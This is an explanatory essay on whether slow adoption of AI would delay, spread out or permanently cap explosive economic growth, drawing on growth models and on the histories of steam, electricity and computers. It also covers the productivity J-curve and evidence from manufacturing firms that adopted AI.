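# Does slow adoption delay AI-driven growth or cap it?

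## What would it mean for slow adoption to delay growth, or to cap it?

Some economists and AI researchers expect that artificial intelligence able to do most human work would push world economic growth to 30 percent a year or more. Others reply that firms take decades to adopt a new technology, because they must redesign jobs, train people, replace old systems and satisfy regulators before they can profit from it. These claims can both be true, but people still disagree about whether slow adoption would only delay the faster growth or prevent it.

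The economist Charles Jones points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* that US growth has held at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. Explosive growth usually means growth about ten times faster than normal. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) define it more exactly as occurring in a year when inflation-adjusted world output exceeds 130 percent of its highest level in any previous year. Using the previous peak excludes economies that are only recovering from a disaster, however quickly they recover. Output doubles in 35 years at 2 percent annual growth, and in less than three years at 30 percent.

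Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a technology, and their actual use of it in their work. Diffusion is the wider process by which a technology spreads through an economy, including the changes in organization, skills and rules that make it useful. A law firm that starts using an AI research tool has adopted it. Diffusion has gone much further once the firm has changed how it trains junior lawyers and prices its work, and knows what the courts will accept. The adoption lag is the time between a technology becoming available and its productive use. Much of that time goes into building intangible capital, meaning productive assets without physical form, such as redesigned processes, trained staff, software and data. The classic examples of such lags come from general-purpose technologies like electricity, which have many uses, keep improving and prompt further inventions.

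Some of the disagreement disappears once forecasters say which date they mean. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably changes productivity, labour markets or security. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right, but they may still disagree about what happens after 2045.

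### Why AI might differ from electricity

Electricity and computers spread almost everywhere, but the growth rate of rich countries stayed about the same. The case for expecting more from AI is that it could replace human workers. Economists call an input to production accumulable if investing output can increase it. Machines are accumulable and human workers are not, so a country that keeps adding machines to the same workforce gains less and less from each new one. If an AI system can do a worker's job, labour becomes accumulable too. Output then pays for more AI workers and machines, which produce more output to invest. This is the reinvestment loop. Erdil and Besiroglu, then both at the research institute Epoch AI, show how strong it could be in a model with no technological progress, where doubling both labour and capital doubles output. Growth in the model depends on the share of output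 invested and the cost of an AI system that does one worker's job. At their rough estimate of $15,000, investing 20 percent of output is enough for growth of 30 percent a year. The estimate is fragile because it assumes that matching a human brain takes about 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second. If it takes ten times as many, they consider explosive growth unlikely at 2023 hardware prices. Their basic calculation also assumes that every new AI worker starts producing at once, which slow adoption puts in doubt.

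### Level effects and growth effects

AI could make the world much richer even if the loop never takes hold. A level effect is a one-time rise in output, and a growth effect is a lasting rise in its growth rate. A company that automates its bookkeeping lowers its costs once, and it can't make the same cut again the next year. When many companies make such cuts at around the same time, the result looks like fast growth until there are few cuts left to make.

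Researchers disagree about how large the one-time gain could be. In an example from Erdil and Besiroglu, AI becomes almost unlimited in nine tenths of all tasks, people remain necessary for the last tenth, and the tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Output still rises a hundredfold. Two effects contribute equally to this rise: everyone moves to the remaining tasks, which get ten times the effort, and nine tenths of the old constraints on production disappear. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, reach a far smaller figure for a narrower case. They calculate that output would rise by only 18 percent if AI performed, with infinite productivity, the cognitive work that now accounts for a third of US output. They automate less of the economy, assume that tasks are even worse substitutes, and leave displaced workers out of the calculation. They use the term "weak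 links" for necessary work that remains slow or costly and so limits the gain from improving everything else.

A level effect, whether 18 percent or a hundredfold, is a total increase, so the growth rate it produces also depends on how many years it takes to arrive.

### Delay, spreading and cap

Slow adoption could change the path of growth in three ways. The figures in the table are illustrations, not forecasts. They are based on the assumptions that output would grow 2 percent a year without AI, and that AI without friction would raise growth to 30 percent a year for ten years from 2035, before it returned to 2 percent.

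| Illustrative path | Peak growth | Years of faster growth | Lasting gain over the path without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No friction | 30% | 2035–2045 | 11-fold |
| Delay | 30% | 2055–2065 | 11-fold |
| Spreading | 8% | 2035–2077 | 11-fold |
| Cap | 5% | 2035–2065 | 2.4-fold |

If slow adoption delays growth, the acceleration comes later but reaches the same peak. People forgo twenty years of higher incomes, but by 2065 output is where it would have been without friction, and the decade of upheaval is as severe as it would have been in 2035. If slow adoption instead spreads growth out, the total gain is the same but takes longer to arrive. Growth of 8 percent a year for four decades would be extraordinary for rich countries, but it would stay well below the explosive threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu give a similar example, in which output rises ten-thousandfold over 80 years, or about 12 percent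 a year.

A cap is a permanent loss. In the table, the cap lowers the final level of output. Output settles at 2.4 times what it would be without AI, instead of 11 times, because some of what the technology could do never happens. A cap can also apply to the growth rate. In that case, the technology would support 30 percent growth for as long as resources allowed, but frictions would hold the economy at 5 percent throughout. To do that, frictions would have to slow the reinvestment loop itself, not just delay its start.

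The differences matter for planning. A government that expects growth to be spread out can adjust taxes, schools and pensions gradually. If growth is delayed instead, the same government will see little change for decades and then have a few years to make all those adjustments.

### Why slow diffusion is compatible with all of them

In 2050, the delayed economy in the table is growing at 2 percent, the capped one at 5 percent and the spread-out one at 8 percent. An observer that year would probably conclude that AI had failed in the delayed economy, even though explosive growth is about to begin there.

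The same problem affects evidence about adoption. Suppose historians found that firms take twenty years on average to put a new technology to productive use. If every firm waits twenty years and then they all switch together, growth is delayed. If some switch immediately and others follow steadily over forty years, the average is still twenty, but the gain is gradual and growth never peaks. If most firms switch after twenty years but hospitals, courts and builders never do, the average among those that switched is also twenty, but output stays well below what the technology would allow because the other firms depend on those that never switch. A long average lag is therefore weak evidence about the peak of growth. It would help more to know how widely the lag varies between firms, whether adoption eventually reaches every necessary task, and whether the lag shortens as AI improves.

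Jones and Tonetti calibrate a model to the past automation of US private business and run it forward under different assumptions about the last few percent of tasks. If machines eventually take over all of them, growth explodes. If people keep 3 percent of tasks forever, growth ends up near 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which the model lets people improve at their work. The two paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, and in both cases income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent above its old trend. The paper is a preliminary draft, and Jones and Tonetti warn that the numbers may change, but the similarity of the early paths depends more on the model's structure than on any one number. The model also has no adoption lag, since firms switch to machines as soon as machines are cheaper. Growth is still slow because the tasks that people do limit total output, so slow growth need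 not be a sign of slow adoption.

Current evidence on adoption and productivity is ambiguous in the same way. According to Sarma and colleagues, people took up chatbots at record speed, but national statistics show no effect. That is consistent with both a technology that is integrating slowly and the early years of one that will prove transformative.

### Who expects what

Erdil and Besiroglu come closest to the view that slow adoption delays growth. They accept that regulation may postpone AI's economic impact, but put the chance that it blocks explosive growth at between 10 and 33 percent. They consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI can do most or all human work. They concede, however, that the gains could be spread over a long period.

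The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect something closer to AI's effects being spread out over time. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* counts even electricity and the internet as normal, so the label does not imply small effects. Slides for a talk by Narayanan with the same title give the timing as "over decades". A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, explains their reasoning using the three stages they distinguish: inventing a better language model, turning it into a useful product such as a legal research tool, and getting law firms in general to use it. In their view, most of what generative AI has achieved so far belongs to the first stage.

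Jones and Tonetti allow for either delay or a cap, depending on whether the last weak links are ever automated. Jones leans towards delay in the working-paper version of his essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), where he writes that the need to automate the vast majority of weak links "delays the large gains". In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog reply to the paper, Bayesian Investor forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest scenario he found there, mainly because he expects automation to come sooner.

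The economist Tyler Cowen comes closest to arguing for a cap. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) starts from the cost disease, the tendency of sectors with slow productivity growth to take up a rising share of the economy. Much of the US economy already consists of inefficient sectors that government runs or subsidizes, and he doubts that they will adopt AI quickly or use it well. His estimate has hardly changed as the technology has advanced. In Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI* (2023), he guessed that advanced AI would add a quarter to half a percentage point to annual US growth. According to the summary of a keynote in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), human bottlenecks will keep growth from rising beyond about 2.5 percent, from about 2 percent. "Relatively slow" could mean that AI will never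 add more than half a point, which would be a cap, or that it will add only this much in the first few decades, which is compatible with a later acceleration.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel rejects the premise that the others share. His essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* calls the diffusion lag "cope for missing capabilities". Firms hire people all the time, he argues, and an AI that matched a person would be easier to take on than a new employee, because it could read a company's files in minutes, share what other copies had learned, and spare the employer the risk of a bad hire. The comparison is less complete than he suggests, because contracts, licences and liability rules already fit human employees. Even so, he is right that if firms made little use of AI in 2025 because the models could not yet do the work, their slowness is weak evidence of how long they would take to adopt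 AI that could.

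## How long did steam, electricity and computers take, and did growth speed up afterwards?

Steam power took 80 to 100 years to make its largest contribution to British growth. Electricity took about 40 years in the United States, and computers took slightly less, counting from the first microchip. None brought growth anywhere near 30 percent a year. The largest contribution came from computers, which added about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth between 1995 and 2004.

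How relevant this history is to AI depends on why the earlier technologies took so long. Firms may be slow to reorganize around a technology that already works, or the technology may not yet be good or cheap enough to be worth adopting, as Patel says of AI in 2025. Both happened in the past. Steam was held back more by its own defects, and electricity more by the factories it had to fit into.

### Electricity in American factories

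Electricity became the standard comparison largely because of *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), in which the economic historian Paul David compared the slow payoff from computers with that from electric power. Engineers around 1900 already foresaw that electricity would transform factories, shops and homes. But David reports that in 1899 only 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors made up less than 5 percent of the power capacity driving factory machinery.

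The reasons lie in how a steam-powered factory worked. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes a single engine turning long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even when the work would have flowed better in another order.

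Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and factories probably first used it to drive machinery a year later. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way. The mill could now draw its power from a dam upriver, but nothing had changed on the factory floor. One shoe factory in Maine kept this arrangement until 1962.

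During the 1890s some owners went further and divided the long shafts into shorter ones, each with its own motor and its own group of machines. They could shut down one department while the others kept working, or put departments in separate wings of a building. This "group drive" typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but the overall saving was small because fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs.

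The large gains came when each machine got its own motor ("unit drive"). The shafts disappeared, so machines could stand in the order the work required, cranes could move overhead, and buildings could be lighter. Unit drive usually cost more to install than group drive. Each motor had to be big enough for its machine's heaviest load, so a plant often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity. Higher output made up for the extra cost. The engineer F. B. Crocker reported in 1901 that factories often produced 20 or 30 percent more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as the shafts.

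The table shows the share of power capacity driving machinery in American factories that was electric. It draws on an earlier report by Devine, *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*.

| Year | Electric share of factory power |
|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% |
| 1899 | 5% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | 53% |
| 1929 | 78% |
| 1939 | 86% |

Engineers knew about unit drive by 1901, but most factories waited another twenty years to adopt it. A main reason, according to David and Wright (1999) in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, was that cheap power from central stations came late. Between 1899 and 1909, factories generated their own electricity for 60 to 70 percent of their motor capacity, according to Devine. Larger power plants and regional networks brought prices down substantially only after about 1914. Political changes helped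 by largely freeing utilities from regulation by individual towns and allowing them to raise money for these networks.

The other reason was that the old factories still worked. An owner would lose money by scrapping a usable steam-era building early, and adding motors to it brought only part of the benefit. Group drive therefore stayed common until the 1920s, when good conditions for investment led firms to build new plants designed for electricity. Although more than half of factory power was electric by 1919, many electrified factories had yet to move away from group drive, the change that mattered most for output.

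### The productivity surge of the 1920s

For about three decades before 1919, American manufacturing output grew less than 1 percent a year faster than the labour and capital used to produce it. Economists call this difference total factor productivity growth. Between 1919 and 1929, it was more than 5 percent a year. According to Devine's article, factory output rose by 64 percent over that decade, while hours worked fell by 5 percent and the capital stock rose by 8 percent.

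The surge was also broad. David and Wright found that productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, as one would expect if the surge had a common cause. Industries that electrified more also tended to get more output from each unit of capital.

Changes in the labour market were another common cause, alongside electricity. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and laws passed in 1921 and 1924 kept it from resuming. After 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of new factories and this new labour market. Their explanation is hard to check factory by factory. According to *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), the original plant-level records of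 the national manufacturing census no longer exist, so the study uses state reports on North Carolina factories from 1905 to 1926 instead.

In manufacturing, the gains look delayed, with thirty poor years followed by a decade in which they arrived together. Across the whole economy, they look more spread out. Total factor productivity rose by 76 percent over the 1920s in manufacturing, but by only 14 percent in farming and 22 percent in the private economy as a whole, or about 2 percent a year. The burst in manufacturing led to only a modest improvement in the national figures because most people worked in other sectors.

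### Why steam took longer

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) measures what steam then did for British growth using growth accounting, which divides a country's growth among its sources. A technology's contribution is the sum of two parts. The first is the share of national income earned by the equipment, multiplied by the growth rate of that equipment per worker. The second is the saving to the economy as the technology becomes cheaper to supply.

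Income from steam engines made up about 1.2 percent of British national income in 1850–70, and steam horsepower per worker grew by 5.2 percent a year. Multiplying the two gives a contribution to growth of 0.06 percentage points a year. Cheaper steam power added another 0.06 points and railways 0.26, bringing the total to its peak of 0.38. Between 1800 and 1830, when steam's share of the economy was even smaller, it added only 0.02 points a year. Any new technology adds little to total growth while it is a very small part of the economy, even if it is growing rapidly.

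Most of the delay came from the limits of early steam engines. Watt's engines worked at low pressure and burned a lot of coal, so water power remained cheaper for many uses. As late as 1830, steam supplied no more of Britain's power than water did. High-pressure engines needed much less coal, but they also needed better boilers, which became practical for textile mills only in the 1840s. A horsepower cost a typical Lancashire textile mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, but only £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910. Crafts (2004) finds that steam had its greatest effect about a hundred years after Watt's invention, once high pressure had made it much more useful.

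This supports Patel's general point that people may be slow to adopt a technology because it isn't good enough yet. British mill owners who kept their water wheels in 1820 were mostly making a sensible choice. The American factories of 1910 fit his point less well, because the better arrangement already existed and some of their competitors were using it.

### Computers and the productivity paradox

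In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics". His remark became known as the Solow paradox. American productivity growth had been weak since the early 1970s, even though businesses were buying more and more computers.

Growth revived soon afterwards. Output per hour in American business outside farming grew by 1.5 percent a year in 1991–95 and by 2.4 percent in 1996–2001, according to figures Crafts took from the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel. Making and using information technology accounted for almost all of the acceleration. But the revival did not last. In Crafts and Woltjer's *Growth accounting in economic history* (2021), which compares all three technologies, the contribution from computers, software and telecommunications equipment more than halved after 2004.

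The table gives their estimates in percentage points of annual labour productivity growth. The last row adds up the yearly contributions to show how much each technology had raised productivity by the end of the period.

| | Steam, Britain | Electricity, US | Computers, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Watt's patent, 1769 | Edison sells power, 1882 | Microchip, 1959 |
| Early contribution | 0.01 (1760–1830) | 0.10 (1899–1919) | 0.77 (1974–95) |
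| Largest contribution | 0.31 (1870–1910) | 0.37 (1919–29) | 1.50 (1995–2004) |
| Contribution afterwards | not estimated | 0.20 (1929–41) | 0.64 (2004–12) |
| Total gain | about 28% (1830–1910) | about 8% (1899–1941) | about 42% (1974–2012) |

Crafts and Woltjer find it puzzling that anyone saw a productivity paradox in 1987, because computers were already adding more to growth each year than steam or electricity ever had. People had expected too much too soon from equipment that still made up a small part of the economy.

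These estimates are rough. The 0.37 for electricity in the 1920s falls to 0.14 without an allowance for the benefits of redesigning factories. For steam after 1870, Crafts's earlier study gives 0.21 instead of 0.31. Statisticians can adjust computer prices for quality improvements better than they can steam engine prices, and Crafts estimates that this exaggerates the contribution of computers by a little under 0.2 points. Growth accounting also doesn't show how fast the economy would have grown without the technology, since people would have invested their money in something else.

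### Have the lags become shorter?

The figures suggest that computers produced a larger total gain than steam in about half the time. Falling prices were probably a major reason. The cost of steam power fell by about 2 percent a year between 1830 and 1910, whereas the quality-adjusted price of computers fell by roughly 20 percent a year from the 1970s to the early 2000s. When a technology gets cheaper that quickly, it becomes worthwhile for one kind of user after another within a few years.

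Adoption was also slow across a wider range of technologies. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated how long 166 countries took to adopt 15 technologies over the past two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though the delay varied widely by country and technology. Newer technologies spread faster.

The case that lags have shortened is weaker for general-purpose technologies alone, because this comparison includes only three and the result depends on the start date. The productivity revival of 1995 came 36 years after the microchip, but about 50 years after the first electronic computers of the 1940s, a longer lag than electricity's.

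If lags are getting shorter, AI's effects would be spread over less time than those of earlier technologies, which would make explosive growth somewhat more likely.

Catch-up growth in poorer countries also gives some evidence of how fast an entire economy can absorb proven technology. After the Second World War, these countries could copy methods that American firms had already tested. Between 1950 and 1974, output per hour grew by 7.1 percent a year in Japan and 5.6 percent in West Germany, compared with 2.7 percent in the United States, according to figures that Crafts and Woltjer reproduce. Erdil and Besiroglu cite China, where output grew by around 10 percent a year for a sustained period and by about 15 percent at its fastest. Some of this growth came from postwar rebuilding and from people leaving farms for factories, rather than from adoption. Even with those advantages, the fastest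 catch-up on record reached only about half the threshold for explosive growth. But these countries still depended on human workers to build and run everything, a limit that advanced AI might remove.

### When a technology arrives but people use little of it

An adoption lag doesn't measure how much people use a technology once it arrives. Comin and Mestieri (2018) separate the lag from the intensity of use in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* They found that over the past two centuries, new technologies have reached poor countries sooner and sooner after reaching rich ones, but the gap in how intensively countries use them has widened. In their model, differences in arrival explain much of the income divergence between rich and poor countries in the nineteenth century, while differences in intensity explain the divergence in the twentieth.

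This distinction matters because late arrival only delays the gains, whereas permanently low use caps them. Use can stay low even if the average lag gets shorter. For example, every hospital in a country could have AI within a year of its release and still use it only to write letters.

Even within a single country, some industries used far more steam power than others. In 1870, a century after Watt's patent, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of Britain's steam power, while farms and most services other than transport used almost none. This uneven use limited British growth during the Industrial Revolution. Crafts and Woltjer report that between 1780 and 1860 total factor productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year in the industries that modernized, but these made up only 29 percent of the economy. It grew by 0.3 percent a year in the rest, which brought the national average down to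 about 0.5 percent.

Frictions explain only part of the difference between countries, though. Poor countries also have less money for equipment, and low wages make replacing workers with machines less worthwhile. Comin and Mestieri's findings show that low use can persist for generations, but they don't establish that a rich country would make so little use of AI once it was cheap and capable.

### Why did growth stay near 2 percent?

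Steam, electricity and computers spread slowly, but factories eventually became electric and offices filled with computers. Yet US output per person kept growing at about 2 percent a year. This is the strongest historical argument against explosive growth. It doesn't depend on people being slow to adopt AI, because even full adoption of the technologies that most changed working life left the long-run growth rate roughly unchanged.

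Growth looks steady partly because it is measured per person. People now work far fewer hours than they did in 1900, and growth per hour has varied more. In the figures that Crafts and Woltjer reproduce, US output per hour grew by 1.6 percent a year in 1890–1913, 3.3 percent in 1913–50, 2.7 percent in 1950–74 and 1.3 percent in 1974–90. So growth did speed up for several decades after electrification began, but by at most 1.7 percentage points, far short of a tenfold acceleration. Electricity's measured contribution accounts for only a small part of that increase, which eventually faded. We would expect this pattern if each new technology raised the level of output, adding to growth only for a while, and the next arrived as the last ran out. Without these successive technologies, growth per person might well have fallen below 2 percent.

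Erdil and Besiroglu accept this argument for technologies in general. They think fusion power, for example, would be valuable but would not cause explosive growth. They make an exception for AI that can do most or all human work. Unlike steam engines or computers, they argue, such AI would make labour accumulable, and labour is the most important input to production. They consider it "very unlikely" that the historical argument would by itself prevent explosive growth.

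They can also point to a much longer history. Growth today is roughly thirty times as fast as it was in the early agricultural era. One explanation is that for most of history, more food allowed more people to survive, and more people had more ideas about how to produce food. This process broke down when richer families began having fewer children. On this view, growth has stayed at a steady 2 percent for the past 150 years because more output no longer produces more workers, and AI could restart the older process. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that economists dispute how well this theory fits the distant past, for which the data are poor.

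Their reply is about the size of AI's eventual effect and gives no reason to think firms would reorganize faster than they did for electricity.

### How much of human work would AI have to replace?

Erdil and Besiroglu's reply requires AI to be capable of "most or all" human tasks, and it matters a great deal which of the two it is. One of their models gives a way to test this. Output is

Y = A × K<sup>β</sup>

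where K stands for everything that investment can increase, A is the level of technology, and β measures how strongly output responds to K. Investment also pays for research, which raises A, although new ideas become harder to find. Using an estimate of how quickly they become harder to find, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth keeps accelerating if β is above about 0.68.

When steam, electricity and computers arrived, investment could increase capital but not labour. Capital receives about a third of income in rich countries, so β was about 0.33, far below the threshold. This gives a simple reason why better machines never set off explosive growth. Workers receive the other two thirds of income. If AI could do the work that earns half of all wages, β would rise to about 0.67 on this calculation, and any further automation would take it past the threshold.

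But the calculation above assumes that the economy can work around a shortage of human labour fairly easily. It sets the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another, at 1. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates for capital and labour in the United States that range from 0.45 to 0.87. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarce input limits total output. As AI makes the automated work abundant, a growing share of income goes to the work that people still do, β falls again, and the acceleration stops. This is why growth stays slow in Jones and Tonetti's model when people keep just 3 percent of tasks. A permanent acceleration therefore requires AI to replace nearly all labour, and perhaps all of it.

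Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that people may always want human beings to do 5 to 10 percent of today's tasks, just as they still pay to watch human chess players. But they argue that even then AI could bring explosive growth while output rose to a much higher level. With an elasticity of 0.7, which they find realistic, output would rise between a thousandfold and ten-thousandfold. With an elasticity of one third and a quarter of tasks left to people, it would rise eightfold. These figures assume that AI supplies almost unlimited amounts of the automated work. They note that if it supplied only nine times as much as people do now, output could rise at most about tenfold.

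If AI has a level effect, the growth it produces depends partly on how quickly it is adopted. Suppose the gain took 40 years to arrive, about as long as electricity took to have its main effect on American growth. A thousandfold gain would still mean growth of about 19 percent a year, far faster than any country has sustained. An eightfold gain would mean a little over 5 percent a year, slower than Japan grew after the Second World War.

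## Why can a new technology lower measured productivity before raising it?

A firm that redesigns its work around a new technology pays people for months or years before the new arrangement produces anything. Statisticians count the hours these people work but little of the intangible capital they build, so measured productivity understates actual productivity. Once the new arrangement is running, this largely uncounted capital raises output, and the measure becomes too high. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson named this pattern in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) after the dip and later climb it makes on a graph.

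The J-curve could explain why national productivity figures stay weak while firms adopt a powerful technology. If it explains the weak figures for AI, slow adoption is probably delaying the gains rather than preventing them.

### A firm that reorganizes for three years

Suppose a firm has 100 employees who produce 100 units of output a year. For three years, five of them stop making products and rebuild the firm's ordering and scheduling around AI. Output falls to 95 units a year. If we value the five employees' work at the output the firm gives up, they build an asset worth 5 units each year. In year 4 they go back to making products, and the firm produces 103 units. The extra 3 units are a yearly return of 20 percent on the 15 units it gave up.

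| | Output counted | Investment not counted | Measured output per worker | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | |
| Year 1 | 95 | 5 | 0.95 | −5% |
| Years 2 and 3 | 95 | 5 a year | 0.95 | 0% |
| Year 4 | 103 | 0 | 1.03 | +8.4% |
| Later years | 103 | 0 | 1.03 | 0% |

The firm was as productive as before during the first three years, because it still made 100 units' worth of things. It recovers its costs by the end of year 8, ignoring interest. Five of the eight extra units in year 4 come from people returning to their old jobs, and growth then drops back to zero, so that year's 8.4 percent jump is not the start of faster growth.

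If every firm reorganized at the same time, national productivity would follow the same path as each firm's. If a tenth of firms started each year for ten years instead, national productivity would still end up 3 percent higher, but it would never fall more than 1.5 percent below its starting level or grow faster than about 0.8 percent a year. Reorganizing delays each firm's gain by three years, and the staggered starts spread the national gain over a longer period.

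### How much investment do the statistics miss?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues work out the error that arises in growth accounting when a technology needs investment that nobody measures:

true productivity growth − measured productivity growth = m × s × (g<sub>I</sub> − g<sub>K</sub>)

Here m is the unmeasured investment that accompanies each measured dollar spent on the technology, s is measured spending on the technology as a share of output, g<sub>I</sub> is the growth rate of that spending, and g<sub>K</sub> is the growth rate of the capital stock. For example, suppose firms spend 1 percent of output on a technology, each dollar comes with nine unmeasured dollars, and spending grows 10 percentage points a year faster than the capital stock. Measured growth is then 0.9 percentage points a year too low.

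The error in measured productivity growth depends on how fast hidden investment is growing, so even a very large amount of it causes little error if it is steady. For example, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in their 2018 draft that each dollar of research and development was associated with two to three dollars of stock-market value. But firms have invested steadily in research for decades, so correcting for the hidden part barely changes measured growth.

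They used stock prices because investors have a reason to value assets that don't appear in a firm's accounts. They lacked the firm-level data to repeat the calculation for software and computer hardware, so they assumed $10 of market value for each dollar spent. That is a little below an earlier estimate of about $12, which was uncertain by several dollars.

On these assumptions, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that productivity was 11.3 percent higher than the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent higher at the end of 2017. Hidden investment therefore lowered measured growth by only about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates.

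Most of the effect came from software. In the 2018 draft, correcting for software investment alone put productivity 18 percent above the official level, and by the end of 2016 the official figures understated growth by 0.86 percentage points a year. Correcting for hardware raised the level by only 4 percent, and because firms had slowed their hardware spending, measured growth was already about 0.2 points too high. The software estimates are probably somewhat too large, since the overall correction for 2017 was 22 percent in the draft but is 15.9 percent in the published version.

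If the right figure were $5 instead of the assumed $10, the correction to growth would fall by more than half. Stock prices can also be high because a firm has little competition or because investors are too optimistic, and this method would count a bubble as hidden capital.

US economic growth was 0.55 percentage points a year slower in 2010–17 than in 2000–07. In the draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that for AI to explain the whole slowdown, each dollar companies spent on it would have needed to come with $2.70 to $4.10 of unmeasured investment. They considered this plausible for 2017, but AI spending had been much smaller only a few years earlier. In their revised working paper, they describe AI's effect on measured productivity as "small but growing".

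### What happened in American factories that adopted AI

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct test by following individual manufacturing firms through confidential US Census Bureau records. It covers industrial AI, such as cameras that learn to spot defects and software that predicts when a machine will need repair. The data on AI use are from 2017 and 2021, before ChatGPT.

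One sample comes from a mandatory survey of plants in 2021. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, a companion paper by McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), reports that the survey covered about 28,500 plants, 22.8 percent of which used AI. The other sample follows about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017, on the assumption that almost none used AI at the start.

McElheran and colleagues made three estimates of the early productivity loss, each for one standard deviation more AI use, which is roughly the typical distance of a plant or firm from the average. In one, they compared plants with similar size, equipment, management and other digital technology, and found that those using more AI were 1.33 percent less productive. In another, they compared each firm with itself five years earlier and found a loss of about 2 percent.

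The third estimate, a loss of about 44 percent, relies on managers' answers about what had kept them from using AI. Plants whose managers did not mention a lack of AI expertise used more AI, and McElheran and colleagues assume that this expertise affects productivity only through AI. They checked the assumption on groups of plants where expertise made no difference to AI use, and found that it made no significant difference to productivity either. But the estimate applies only to plants on the borderline of adopting, about 3 percent of the sample. These plants often belonged to large companies but had digitized little of their information, so the smaller estimates are a better guide to the typical factory.

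Some of the loss was real disruption. Plants that adopted AI accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. Their profits fell too, but hidden investment could also explain that, because wages for people redesigning a process reduce current profits.

Firms that used AI in 2017 and were still operating in 2021 grew faster than others over those four years in sales, employment and output per worker. Employment grew by 0.8 percent with one standard deviation more AI use, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5 percent. At younger plants, the same difference in AI use was associated with about 2 percent more growth in output per worker. This would roughly offset the early loss, though the two figures use different measures of productivity.

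Older firms gained less, and much of the initial loss was at plants at least 25 years old. These plants had often stopped reviewing performance figures with frontline staff and making sure everyone knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues attribute about half of the older plants' loss to dropping such practices. In effect, adopting AI destroyed some of the intangible capital these plants already had.

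The later gains may be overstated because they exclude firms that closed before 2021. McElheran and colleagues also could not observe when the gains first exceeded the costs. An earlier Census Bureau version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* claimed "causal evidence" of a J-curve, but the abstract of the December 2025 draft no longer includes that phrase.

More recent data are consistent with a J-curve in profits but not yet with higher productivity. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score large American companies' use of AI from their annual reports for 2016 to 2025. Profit margins followed a J-curve from no adoption to deep adoption, but revenue per employee was not significantly related to AI use. They don't claim that AI caused the difference in profits, and profitable companies may have more money to spend on AI.

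### Why automating half a job can save nothing

AI seems to help individual workers more than it helps their employers. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on generative AI, reports productivity gains of 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials and 15 to 30 percent in field experiments. Gains were generally smaller still in natural experiments, where researchers study changes they did not arrange. Traditional companies often changed little about how they organized work, even when individual employees became more productive.

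One reason may be that doing one task in a job can make a worker faster at another. The economist Philip Trammell gives an example in Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026). A programmer spends half the day writing code and half fixing errors in it. AI takes over the writing, but the programmer is only half as fast at fixing code they didn't write. The fixing now takes all day, so the AI has saved no time. If AI can later fix the errors too, it saves the whole day.

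Trammell argues in *Workflows and Automation* (2025) that automating the first few tasks in a closely connected group adds little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing some of those tasks by hand to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks adds more, and the gain is even larger if machines can learn from experience and do a wider range of tasks than any one person.

Another reason to automate several tasks together is that it reduces the checking people have to do. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps. If AI does several steps in a row, a person needs to check only the final result. In the paper's example, a data scientist could have AI find the data, analyse them and draft a report, and then check only the report.

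Suppose each of these three steps takes an hour by hand and each check takes 30 minutes. If AI never made mistakes, checking every step would reduce the work from three hours to 90 minutes, and checking only the report would reduce it to 30 minutes.

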